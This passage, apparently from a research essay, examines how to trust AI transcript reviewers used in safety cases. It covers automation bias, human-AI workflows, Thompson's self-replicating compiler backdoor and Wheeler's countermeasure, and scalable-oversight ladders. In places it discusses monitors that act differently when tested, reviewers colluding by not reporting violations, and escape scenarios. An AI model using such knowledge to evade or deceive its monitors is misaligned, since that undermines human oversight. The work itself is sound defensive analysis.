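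The company can also mix known violations into the reviewer's ordinary work without marking them as tests, and compare the reviewer's catch rate there with its rate in an announced test. With 200 violations in each setting, the comparison would detect a drop from 90% to 80% about four times in five. But if the planted violations look artificial, the reviewer may treat them all as tests, and equal rates would then be weak evidence that it performs as well when it isn't being tested.

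The company would also benefit from knowing what the developer rewarded when training the reviewer, and whether the reviewer shares a developer or a training process with the agent it judges. DO-330 does not require such evidence at TQL-5, because a conventional checker has no comparable training history. A company that rents its model depends on the provider to disclose this information.

Sion and April point out that a verifier rewarded for letting software through has the same incentive as the builder. Removing that reward makes bad faith less likely but does not rule it out. Tan cites a possibly more practical argument by Bloomfield and Rushby that where engineers can give only weak assurance about a component, the rest of the system should compensate, for example with a well-assured guard or a different kind of backup.

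People can supply some of that backup by reading a random sample of the runs that the reviewer passed. If the sample is drawn after the reviewer has given its verdicts, the reviewer can't treat those runs differently, so the sample covers selective errors as well as accidental ones. If people read 300 of 10,000 passed runs, make no mistakes and find no violations, then probably fewer than 1% of the passed runs contain one. But if five of the 10,000 runs contained serious violations, the sample would have only a 14% chance of including any of them, so the company should also read every run in which the agent came within reach of something valuable.

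## When a human checks the AI tool's output

Reading a random sample of passed runs protects the company only if the readers notice violations that the transcript reviewer missed. Regulators rely on the same ability when they exempt a tool whose output a person fully verifies, since the exemption does not specify how many errors that person must catch. Staff could read each transcript before seeing the reviewer's verdict, read the two together, or approve the verdict after reading only the reviewer's explanation. A company might call any of these verification, but experiments suggest that some catch more errors than others.

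### How people respond to wrong advice

Many of the experiments on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, come from medicine, where researchers know the right answer and can plant wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

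Training people to evaluate AI output does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases after completing a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. The others could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases, and they scored 14 percentage points lower. Nobody had to use the advice, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Because the trial compared flawed advice with correct advice, it does not show that flawed advice is worse than none. However, a study of 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, found that wrong advice reduced accuracy below the level people reached without help.

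Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments of whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice led them to change 38 correct judgements to wrong ones and 29 wrong judgements to correct ones, so answering alone first did not fully protect them from being misled. Time pressure barely changed the number of these reversals but made the experts' estimates less accurate. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the predicted rate of following wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks was 8% for American military cadets and 18% for the general public.

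Motivation may partly explain why some studies find automation bias and others don't. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks from their own work, whereas five of the nine had online workers judging things they had no stake in. Effort matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work. Correcting an AI tool would similarly take extra work for staff with hundreds of long transcripts to read.

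### Omissions and explanations

These experiments mostly tested whether people accept a wrong answer. Omissions, such as a missing hazard or an unflagged violation, are the greater worry in safety work. *For the record*, a review of speech recognition in healthcare, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in draft notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to recognise what is absent.

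The code review experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) is closer to safety work. In it, 29 professional developers reviewed code, sometimes starting from a review by GPT-4. They adopted 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised and focused on the code it flagged, so they may have overlooked problems elsewhere. They saved no time, because they had to check its comments. Developers may still like starting from an AI review. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at one Swedish company generally preferred a tool that presented its review first to one that only answered questions.

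An AI tool's explanations don't always help people judge its advice. Tan cites a 2021 experiment that found explanations can make people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it is correct. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another study, in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) points to research that found explanations do help when checking the AI's answer is much easier than doing the task alone.

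A person can check a flag from the transcript reviewer in minutes by reading the passages it quotes. They can't check a clean verdict this way, so its explanation, however fluent, is more likely to reassure the reader than to reveal a problem the tool missed.

### The competence shadow

Siddique uses the term "competence shadow" for the way an AI-written analysis narrows what its human reader thinks of. His model, from March 2026, has four mechanisms. Each one multiplies the reader's ability to find hazards that the AI missed by a number below 1:

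- Scope framing (0.8). The AI's list suggests what counts as a hazard. For a robot that looks after elderly people at home, the list might cover collisions and mechanical failures but leave out how someone with dementia might behave around the robot.
- Attention (0.3). Engineers spend most of their time checking the hazards on the list and have only 30% left to look for others.
- Confidence (0.7). An engineer who thinks of a hazard that the AI did not list may doubt it and drop it.
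- Time (0.6). Managers see the AI finish in minutes and cut the schedule by 40%.

The product is about 0.10. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which an engineer working alone would find 85 and the AI finds 65. An engineer who reads the AI's analysis first keeps its 65 hazards but finds only about 9% of the other 35 (0.85 × 0.10), or three. The final list has 68 hazards, 17 fewer than the engineer would have found alone.

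If the human and the AI worked separately and pooled their lists, and their errors were independent, they would miss about five hazards (15% of the 35 that the AI missed) and find about 95. Both cases involve the same people and tool, and differ only in the order of work and the time allowed.

Siddique compares four ways of combining human and AI work:

| Arrangement | Formula for the share of hazards found | Result |
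|---|---|---|
| A person reads the AI's analysis, then adds to it | AI's share + (1 − AI's share) × person's share × 0.10 | 68% |
| People and the AI work separately, then pool their findings | 1 − chance that everyone misses the hazard, with an allowance for shared blind spots | 88% |
| The AI does only formatting, cross-referencing and similar tasks | person's share × (1 − small loss from tasks on the wrong side of the line) | 84% |
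| A person finishes an analysis, then the AI looks for gaps | person's share + (1 − person's share) × AI's share × 0.49 | 90% |

The 0.49 in the last row assumes that the AI keeps 70% of its ability after seeing the person's analysis and that the person accepts 70% of what the AI adds.

The 88% and the 68% are not directly comparable, because the 88% assumes three people working separately and the 68% assumes one person. With one person, the formula gives 84%. This is less than the 85% the person finds alone, which is impossible for a pooled list that includes everything the person found. The allowance for shared blind spots evidently also lowers the person's own share, and the 85% baseline does not reflect that. Working separately still gives a much higher figure than reading the AI's analysis first.

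All the numbers in the model are assumptions. Siddique chose values he considered plausible given research on automation bias, and says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The attention figure probably exaggerates the effect, because it implies that an engineer with 30% of the time finds 30% as many hazards. People usually find the obvious ones early, so the loss should be smaller.

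The conclusion depends on the engineer losing much of their ability to find hazards, but not on the exact values. If the AI finds 65 of 100 hazards, the engineer has to find 20 of the other 35 to match the 85 they would find alone. This requires them to keep about 67% of their usual ability, and in the model they keep 10%. If the true figure is above 67%, reading the AI's analysis first is better than having no AI.

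The result also depends on how many hazards the AI finds. At Siddique's values, reading the AI's list first does no harm if the AI finds at least 84% of the hazards. (The paper prints 74%, but its formula gives 84%.) Even then, working separately finds more hazards. If the AI finds 95 of the 100 hazards, an engineer who reads its list first leaves between four and five undiscovered. Working separately would leave about one, again assuming independent errors.

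### A trial that varied the order

In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American physicians diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to collaborate with them. The group that could use the AI from the start scored 85%. The other group scored 75% on their own, then 82% after consulting the AI and revising their answers. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant, but the group that had the AI from the start did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

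The AI alone scored 87%, well above the unaided physicians. With those scores and Siddique's other values, his formulas give about 88% when the AI goes first and 86% when it goes second. That is the same order as in the trial, so the result is weaker evidence against the competence shadow than it appears. The comparison is rough, because a diagnosis score is not a share of hazards found. Because the AI outscored the physicians, the trial provides little evidence about Siddique's main concern, an AI that knows less than the person reading its work.

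It also found that the physician's answer influenced the AI when the AI went second, even though researchers had told it to analyse each case independently first. In a sample of cases where the AI had that answer, its own list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first. An AI that sees an engineer's hazard list before looking for gaps may similarly repeat the engineer's view of the system. The company can avoid this by giving the AI only the system description and comparing the two lists afterwards.

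### Qualifying the workflow

Siddique proposes qualifying the workflow. To do this, an assessor would ask which arrangement produced each analysis and how much of the content came from the AI. If people read the AI's work first, the assessor would also ask for evidence that the AI was good enough for that to be safe. Two hazard tables can look identical even though an engineer thought hard about one and merely approved the other, so the company would need records of the process, such as a dated copy of the engineer's own analysis, saved before anyone opened the AI's.

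A comparison of two medical trials supports the idea. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with an ordinary chatbot scored 76% and physicians without it scored 74%. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring, and their unaided physicians and AI each scored about the same as in the earlier trial. But physicians who used an AI set up for collaboration gained 7 to 10 points instead of 2. The way people worked with the AI probably explains some of the difference, although the physicians in the later trial also had more experience with AI.

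DO-330 already qualifies a tool for one use on one project. Workflow qualification would extend this practice by requiring the company to test its staff and the tool together. For the transcript reviewer, the company could take transcripts with known violations that the tool had passed, give them to staff in the usual way and under the usual deadlines, and count how many violations they caught. Staff may read more carefully if they know about the test, so the company should mix these transcripts into their normal work. The result would apply only to that workload, so the company would need to repeat the test if a manager later halved the reading time, even though the tool had not changed.

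Nobody seems to have run a controlled experiment of this kind with safety engineers, and Siddique calls for one. In the meantime, hiding the reviewer's verdicts from staff who reread a sample of runs takes almost no extra work. The sample should include some flagged runs, because staff who know that the reviewer passed every run effectively know its verdicts already.

### A separate rule for each piece of work

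Whole projects contain many kinds of work, and a human check suits only some of them. In October 2026, Tan published a framework that divides a project into units and gives each unit one of these arrangements:

| What the AI does | What decides whether the result is acceptable | What this guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the result | A conventional program checks it against an approved formal rule | The result meets the rule, if the program is sound |
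| Produces the result | A score has to pass a threshold, which the company sets using cases with known answers | Errors among accepted results stay below a stated rate, for one kind of input and one version of the AI |
| Drafts the result | An authorised person accepts, revises or rejects it | That person accepted it |
| Gives advice | An authorised person produces the result | That person produced it |
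| Nothing, because an established tool does the work | The tool's existing evidence | The tool stays in place |
| Nothing, and people usually do the work | The existing process | No AI output went into the result |

Each unit has a record of its requirement, its arrangement and any fallback for rejected results, such as another attempt or manual work. The record also lists the conditions the guarantee depends on and the kind of evidence for each: a proof, data, a decision by someone with authority, or engineering judgement. The AI may take part only when every condition has adequate evidence.

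If the transcript reviewer's clean verdicts go into the safety case unread, the company needs the threshold arrangement, with trusted reference verdicts and a fixed model version. If a manager signs off on the verdicts, this becomes human acceptance, which gives a much weaker guarantee. Tan states that a person's authority to accept something does not make the decision correct. The company can record that staff judged the transcripts before seeing the AI's verdicts, but the guarantee does not depend on this.

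Tan tried the framework on a structural analysis of a tapered aluminium spar in an aircraft wing. The project had 17 units. In one, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that generated the spar's geometry. Conventional tools handled six units. People accepted or rejected drafts in four, and made the decisions with AI advice in the other six.

The AI wrote the geometry program in only one unit, and all 23 deterministic checks applied to that unit. Before the run, Tan had tested the checking software on 32 cases, including deliberately altered designs that it had to reject. Claude's first attempt passed every check. If Claude had failed three times, an engineer would have written the program instead, and that version would have had to pass the same checks.

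The software did not pass the stress result for the flange and left it to human judgement, although the margin looked large. The highest relevant stress was 246.5 megapascals, about half the 469 at which the metal would yield. But a stress calculation divides the part into small elements, and the calculated stress should settle as the elements get smaller. In the last refinement it rose by 25.9%, when the rule allowed 5%.

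The cause was a gap in the rule, which made an exception for unreliable stress values at the spar's clamped end but not at the loaded end. Tan had worked from an AI-assisted draft and approved the acceptance criteria without noticing the gap, although an engineer working without AI might have missed it too. Because Tan had fixed the rule in advance, the gap led to an unresolved result instead of a convenient change to the rule.

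The case shows that someone can apply the framework to a real calculation. It provides little evidence that the human checks work, because Tan both ran the study and made the judgements, and the study had no comparison with engineers working without AI.

### How good people are without the tool

Critics of strict rules for AI tools can reasonably object that unaided people make mistakes too, and that companies seldom measure how many. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that even a mediocre AI improves safety when it works alongside a fallible person. If their misses are independent, a person who finds 80% of hazards and an AI that finds 70% will together find 94%, because only 6% escape both (0.2 × 0.3). Without that assumption, the joint result could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, and even the 80% minimum assumes that the AI doesn't distract the person from their own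 search.

Some people go further and argue that human checking can make results worse. In the 2024 trial, the chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians, so physicians who had access to it lost most of its advantage. According to Medical Economics, an essay in the medical journal JAMA argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms the two together. If an AI transcript reviewer consistently outperformed staff, letting them overrule its verdicts could reduce accuracy. But the company would need to measure how well staff perform without the AI to know that it outperformed them.

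A poor measure can make the baseline misleading. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written code with production code written by engineers at the car supplier AUMOVIO. The AI's C code broke fewer of the researchers' rules. The researchers concluded that this reflected how their simple pattern checkers scored code, and did not show that the AI's code was better.

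Tan works out what a company would have to know to compare an AI-assisted process with the existing one. Suppose the AI reviewer decides the transcripts it is confident about and sends the rest to people. The change in the share of correct verdicts is at least:

share the AI decides × (people's error rate on those transcripts − AI's error rate on them − error from flaws in the rule)

The people's error rate has to come from the same transcripts that the AI decides. Suppose people get 8% of all verdicts wrong, but only 2% on the easier transcripts that the AI decides. If the AI decides 80% of the transcripts, gets 3% of them wrong and applies a flawless rule, the new process is 0.8 percentage points worse than the old one (0.8 × (2 − 3)). A company that used the overall 8% would calculate a 4-point improvement.

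The formula also assumes that people do as well as before on the transcripts the AI sends them. This may not hold if they see the AI's tentative verdict, or if they now get only difficult cases.

A fair comparison of people and the AI would give both the same transcripts, score both against reference verdicts that came from neither, and allow people their normal working time. It would count misses and false alarms separately. It would also test people working with the AI in both orders, with the AI judging first and with the person judging first, because a single "human plus AI" group cannot show whether a poor result comes from the tool or from how people used it.

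## Whether trust in an AI assessor can be established without assuming it

A company that can't get independent reference verdicts may use one AI assessor to validate another, but then it needs a reason to trust the first. This seems circular, and some critics think the problem can't be solved.

### The circularity argument

Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. People cannot check the safety evidence unaided.
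2. They therefore rely on an AI assessor.
3. Relying on it is justified only if somebody has shown that it is reliable.
4. Showing this takes more evidence of the same kind, which people cannot check unaided either.
5. So people must either assume that some assessor is reliable or check each assessor with another, without end.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that when one language model judges another's output, the judgement is the same kind of thing as the output, so the justification is inherently circular. On this view, neither a better model nor calibration can remove the circularity.

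The first premise is true of 10,000 transcripts but false of 300, which people can read. It supports the fourth premise only if it means that people cannot check even a sample. That is false for the password rule but may be true for harder tasks, such as translating a model's internal activity into text.

The second premise describes a choice, because a company could instead keep stray passwords out of the agent's reach and would then need less evidence about what the agent does with them.

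The third premise holds for a safety case, because the case has to persuade a regulator who may doubt the tool. Philosophers dispute the premise as a general claim, because people seem to learn a lot by looking before they have shown that their eyes are reliable.

The fourth premise is the weakest. If an engineer plants a violation in a transcript, the correct verdict is known to be "rule broken" without an assessor's judgment. Calibration against planted violations therefore uses a different kind of evidence, and the strong version of the argument is wrong about it. The argument is right about a company whose only reference verdicts come from a language model.

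### A compiler that survives inspection

Computer scientists have worried about a similar circularity for decades. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a compiler that inserts a backdoor into other programs, although nothing in the compiler's source code reveals it.

He began with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can carry any amount of extra material, which it copies too.

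Next, Thompson showed that a compiler can contain information that its source code leaves out. The C compiler is itself written in C. To make it treat the symbol \v as a vertical tab, he wrote the tab's code number, 11, into the source and compiled it. He could then replace the number with \v itself, because the new compiler already translated \v to 11. The number was gone from the source, but every later version of the compiler would still contain it.

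Finally, Thompson planted two pieces of code in the compiler. One recognised the Unix login program and made it accept a password he knew. The other recognised the compiler itself and put both pieces back in. After compiling this version once, he could delete both pieces from the source. Anyone who recompiled the clean source with the compromised compiler would get another compromised compiler, however carefully they had read the source.

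### Checking one compiler with another

Thompson concluded that nobody can trust code they did not totally create themselves. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, showed that this is too pessimistic. Suppose an engineer has a suspect compiler and its source code, and wants to know whether the two correspond. If the suspect supposedly compiled itself, the method is:

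1. Compile the suspect's source with an unrelated second compiler. The resulting program will differ from the suspect bit by bit, because the second compiler generates different machine code, but it should behave as the source prescribes.
2. Use that new program to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the final result with the suspect, bit by bit.

A suspect without hidden code and the program from the first step both do what the source prescribes, so they should produce identical files from the same input. If the suspect contains hidden code, the files will differ, because the suspect never ran and so could not copy that code into the result. Wheeler formally proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

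The second compiler requires little trust. It can be slow, have bugs and even contain malicious code, provided that none of this affects the result when it compiles this particular source. It must, however, interpret the programming language as the source requires. The engineer also has to trust the computer that runs the test, the program that compares the files and the way the files were obtained. The suspect compiler's source must also describe a deterministic compiler, because otherwise a compiler that has not been tampered with could fail the test.

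To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both the suspect compiler and the second compiler used to check it. Wheeler points out in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that a second compiler written long before the suspect one is unlikely to contain code aimed at it.

Knight and Leveson's finding that separately written programs fail together does not invalidate Wheeler's method of checking one compiler with another. They ran their programs on a million inputs, but the only input that matters here is the source code. Two compilers are also extremely unlikely to acquire the same self-copying corruption by accident, since writing it takes clever programming. Wheeler concedes that an ordinary bug shared by both compilers could go unnoticed.

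Passing the test shows only that the program corresponds to its source. Somebody still has to read the source, but that is far easier than reading machine code.

### The counterpart for a trained model

For a trained model, the training data and recipe roughly correspond to the source code, the training software to the compiler, and the weights to the compiled program. An auditor could in principle retrain the model with different software and compare the weights.

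In practice, honest retraining usually gives different weights because rounding depends on the order of addition, which is also why a rented model's answers can vary. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) explains that developers can make training repeatable on one platform and software release, but generally cannot guarantee identical results across different kinds of processor. *Hawkeye* (2026) concludes that a mismatch found in an audit therefore does not show wrongdoing.

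In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed this obstacle for a small language model with 1.6 billion parameters by fixing the order of every sum, the order of the training data and the way the software draws random numbers. Anyone can now replay any step of the training on an ordinary computer and get exactly the published result. Training this way took about five times as much computing as standard software would have needed. Replaying the whole run on one machine is infeasible, so Donaghy and colleagues want many auditors to check a few steps each.

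This still differs from Wheeler's method because the auditors use the same library of mathematical operations that was used to train the model, though on different hardware. A fault in the library's design could therefore appear in both the original and the replay. A second library, written separately to the same rules, would be closer to Wheeler's second compiler.

The other gap is harder to close because nobody can read the 400 billion tokens that OPEN-1B trained on and work out how it would judge a transcript. Wheeler's method is useful because people can work out what a program will do from its source code. The audit shows whether the developer trained the model as declared, so it would expose a hidden behaviour that depended on undisclosed data, but Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that it does not remove biases.

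The problem may grow as AI agents start to rewrite themselves. Roesner and Kohno (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that contamination in such agents often persists through later rounds of clean improvement.

Instead of comparing weights, a company could run two separately trained reviewers on the same transcripts and compare their verdicts. But the result would not be decisive, as it is in Wheeler's comparison, because two honest reviewers will disagree about some transcripts anyway and may agree only because models share errors. Wheeler's reply to Knight and Leveson does not help here, since reviewers read thousands of different inputs and can easily acquire the same fault by accident.

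### Using perception to test perception

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, examines the circle in its most general form by asking how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The obvious way is to collect a track record of cases in which perception was correct, such as when someone sees a goldfinch and one is there. But confirming that the goldfinch is there requires somebody to look, which relies on sense perception again. A camera only postpones the problem, because somebody has to look at the photograph or read the output of a second instrument that analyzes it.

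Alston calls a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from that source. He thinks perception, memory and reasoning are plausibly all basic.

William Alston accepts that some circular arguments can justify a belief. If perception is in fact reliable, and if people can have justified beliefs without first proving this, then a track record can justify the belief that perception is reliable. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes his reservation that the same is true of crystal balls. If crystal balls were reliable, their record would show it, so the argument does not separate sources that deserve trust from those that don't. It also cannot persuade anyone who already has a reason to doubt the source, because that person will doubt the premises as well.

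The encyclopedia illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge without knowing whether it works. Whenever it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After many readings, the gauge has a perfect record in her notes, but she has never looked in the tank. A company does the same if it scores a transcript reviewer against labels that the reviewer wrote.

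Alston's account therefore permits people to rely on perception and reasoning without prior proof, as everyone has to, but it does not permit a company to answer doubts about a tool with the tool's own output. A transcript reviewer is not a basic source, because people can read the transcripts themselves. Its owner can therefore check its reliability without assuming it, which nobody can do with perception.

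### When experts disagree about the right answer

Reading the transcripts settles the matter only if people agree on what a correct verdict is. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, studied a case in which they did not. The physicist Joseph Weber said he had detected gravitational waves, and others built detectors and disagreed. A good detector is one that finds the waves if they are there, but without a good detector nobody could say whether they were there. Collins named this the experimenters' regress, and *Experimenter's Regress* (Voleti, 2021) quotes his 1985 description of it.

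Collins also studied scientists who built lasers. They escaped the regress easily because everyone agreed that the laser ought to work, and a laser that could vaporise concrete was plainly working. A transcript reviewer for the password rule is more like the laser. A tool that reports whether a model is secretly deceptive is more like Weber's detector, because experts may disagree about what deception would look like and whether the model is deceptive.

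Physicists had settled the dispute by 1975, agreeing that Weber's claim was unsubstantiated, according to Nautilus. One problem was that he had found matching signals from two detectors in data taken four hours apart. A real wave could not explain such a match, so it counted against Weber whatever anyone thought about gravitational waves. A company can test its AI reviewer in a similar way by giving it transcripts of runs in which there was nothing to log in to. Any flag for a stolen password in those transcripts must be false.

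On Cardiff University's website, Collins denies having argued that Weber's critics were irrational or that scientists cannot replicate experiments. So on his account, experts can reach a reasonable conclusion by weighing many kinds of evidence, but they cannot treat one test as decisive while they still disagree about what a working instrument would find. An AI assessor may respond differently to planted violations than to real ones, just as a physicist's detector may respond differently to an artificial signal than to a real gravitational wave.

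### The first thermometers

At one time, there was no trusted thermometer to check others against. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes, summarises the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of how scientists managed without one. In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that every workman who made thermometers kept his own standard. Makers needed fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, but they needed a thermometer to be sure that water always boils at the same temperature.

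Even with fixed points at 0 and 100, different liquids disagreed in between. NYU's notes give these readings:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The best liquid would be one that expands evenly as the temperature rises, but finding it seems to require knowing the temperature already.

In the 1840s the French scientist Henri Victor Regnault made progress with a more modest test. If thermometers of the same type gave different readings in the same conditions, they could not all be right, so that type failed. Air thermometers passed more convincingly than their rivals. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes this agreement, which Regnault called comparability, as a minimal condition for measuring anything. Agreement was not final proof, because he could always have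 varied something else. Chang calls the wider process epistemic iteration. Scientists provisionally accept a standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

A company can apply Regnault's test to a transcript reviewer by rewording the prompt and checking whether the verdicts change, but consistent verdicts are not enough to establish trust. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites large evaluations in which AI judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time and were still systematically biased. Agreement between different judges is not enough either. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), judges from two companies scored AI agents' scientific work very similarly, with a correlation of 0.91, but the scores changed only slightly when researchers altered the underlying data.

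Chang's history therefore shows that measurement can start without any trusted instrument, but that agreement between instruments is not proof that they are right. It also shows why extending a scale beyond its tested range calls for caution. Regnault tested his thermometers only up to about 340°C. When the potter Josiah Wedgwood proposed a scale for the far higher temperatures of kilns, his critics used rival standards that, according to NYU's notes, were as poorly established as his. Their main strength was that they agreed with one another. A transcript reviewer has the same problem when it judges an agent much more capable than any in its tests.

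### A ladder of assessors

People could extend trust to stronger AI assessors in stages. They would first qualify a modest assessor whose work they can check, then use it to help qualify a stronger one, and so on. This resembles recursive reward modelling, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes as using models trained on human preferences to help train successively more capable models.

Suppose each step of a five-step ladder has a 5% chance of accepting an unsound assessor. If the errors are independent, the chance that no step accepts one is 0.95 to the power 5, or about 77%.

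If the errors are dependent, and each step still has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that no step fails can be anywhere from 75% to 95%. It is 75% if the failures never coincide, and 95% if one shared flaw, such as a badly worded rule, causes every failure, because the steps then all fail together or not at all. A failure caused by a shared flaw would be very hard to notice, though, since every assessor on the ladder would agree with the others.

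The 5% may also rise, because stronger assessors are harder to judge. If it rises by five percentage points at each step, from 5% to 25%, the chance that all five hold falls to 44%.

Selection can matter even more. A company is more likely to know how often its test passes an unsound candidate than how often an accepted candidate is unsound, and the second figure depends on the candidates. Suppose the test passes 5% of unsound candidates and 90% of sound ones, and the company keeps trying candidates until one passes:

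| Share of candidates that are unsound | Chance that an accepted one is unsound | Chance that all five steps hold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 97% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 76% |
| 90% | 33% | 13% |

The test alone therefore doesn't determine whether a ladder works. If developers train candidates to pass the test, more unsound candidates will pass, and the results in every row will get worse.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) work out when overseeing a strong model through a series of intermediate models is better than overseeing it directly. They treat each step as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to evade it, and multiply the overseer's chances of winning each game to get the chance that the whole series succeeds. They measure skill on the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point advantage means odds of ten to one.

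Suppose the model at the top is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, but overseeing is easier than evading, which gives an overseer a 600-point advantage against an equally capable opponent. If skill at the game rises point for point with capability, the first overseer succeeds 24% of the time when it oversees the top model directly. Oversight succeeds 58% of the time with two steps and 68% with four, because each overseer faces an opponent closer to its own capability. With ten steps, the figure falls to 61% because there are more chances to fail. If evading is easier than overseeing, adding steps lowers the chance of success.

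Engels and colleagues then had language models from 2025 and earlier play four such games, and used the results to estimate how often the best ladder would succeed across a 400-point gap:

- 51.7% for judging a debate between two models
- 13.5% for finding the hidden killer in the party game Mafia
- 10.0% for finding malicious code hidden in a program
- 9.4% for stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated war game

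The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The models were only role-playing deception. Engels and colleagues also tested single steps, not whole ladders, and they warn that dependence between real steps could compound errors or reduce them.

A company can avoid much of this arithmetic by testing every assessor on the ladder directly. If the fifth assessor catches all 299 planted violations, that result does not depend on whether the first four were sound, provided none of them supplied the correct verdicts. The earlier assessors can still help by suggesting difficult cases.

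### Where the regress can stop

Direct tests like this need something outside the ladder to fix the correct verdict. There are four main candidates, and each depends on an assumption of its own:

| Outside anchor | What fixes the verdict | What the company still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes observed later | Login records, or a complaint from the password's owner | The violations that come to light are typical of the rest |
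| Planted faults | The engineer who planted them | The reviewer treats planted and real violations alike |
| Small checkers | A program that people can review in full, such as a checker for proof certificates | The formal rule expresses the real requirement |
| Tasks easier to verify than to perform | A person who checks a specific passage or claim | Somebody points out the passages that matter |

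Later outcomes are the most convincing check on an AI reviewer because the cases are real, but they arrive slowly and in small numbers. Suppose 12 cases of password misuse come to light over a year, and the reviewer had passed four of those runs. Its observed miss rate is one third, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 65%. A good outcome is weaker evidence than a bad one, because an agent can finish its task properly after using a stolen password, and nobody may ever complain. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* cites a study in which AI judges found only 45% of the defects in an agent's work when its final answer was correct.

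Engineers can make up for the small number of real cases by planting faults, since the supply is limited only by how fast they can write them. They can then use the real cases to check whether the planted ones are realistic. If a reviewer catches 95% of planted violations but only eight of the 12 real ones, the planted cases are probably too easy.

Small checkers give the firmest verdicts, but only for requirements that people can state formally. For other work, researchers have tried to make verification easier. One method is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that the competition is meant to bring out information the judge might otherwise miss. If a transcript appears clean, one model could argue that the agent broke the rule and quote its best evidence, and a person would read only the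 disputed passages. This fails if neither model finds the violation, or if both choose not to report it.

A company that uses the four anchors still has to trust people's eyes, memory and reasoning, but it does not have to assume that its AI assessor is reliable. The circularity argument, that such an assumption is unavoidable, therefore holds only where no anchor is available. For example, there is no anchor for the claim that a model has no hidden loyalty if any such loyalty has never shown itself, planted loyalties may not resemble it, and nobody can check the assessor's reading of the model's internal activity. A safety case that makes such a claim has to list the assessor in its trusted base.
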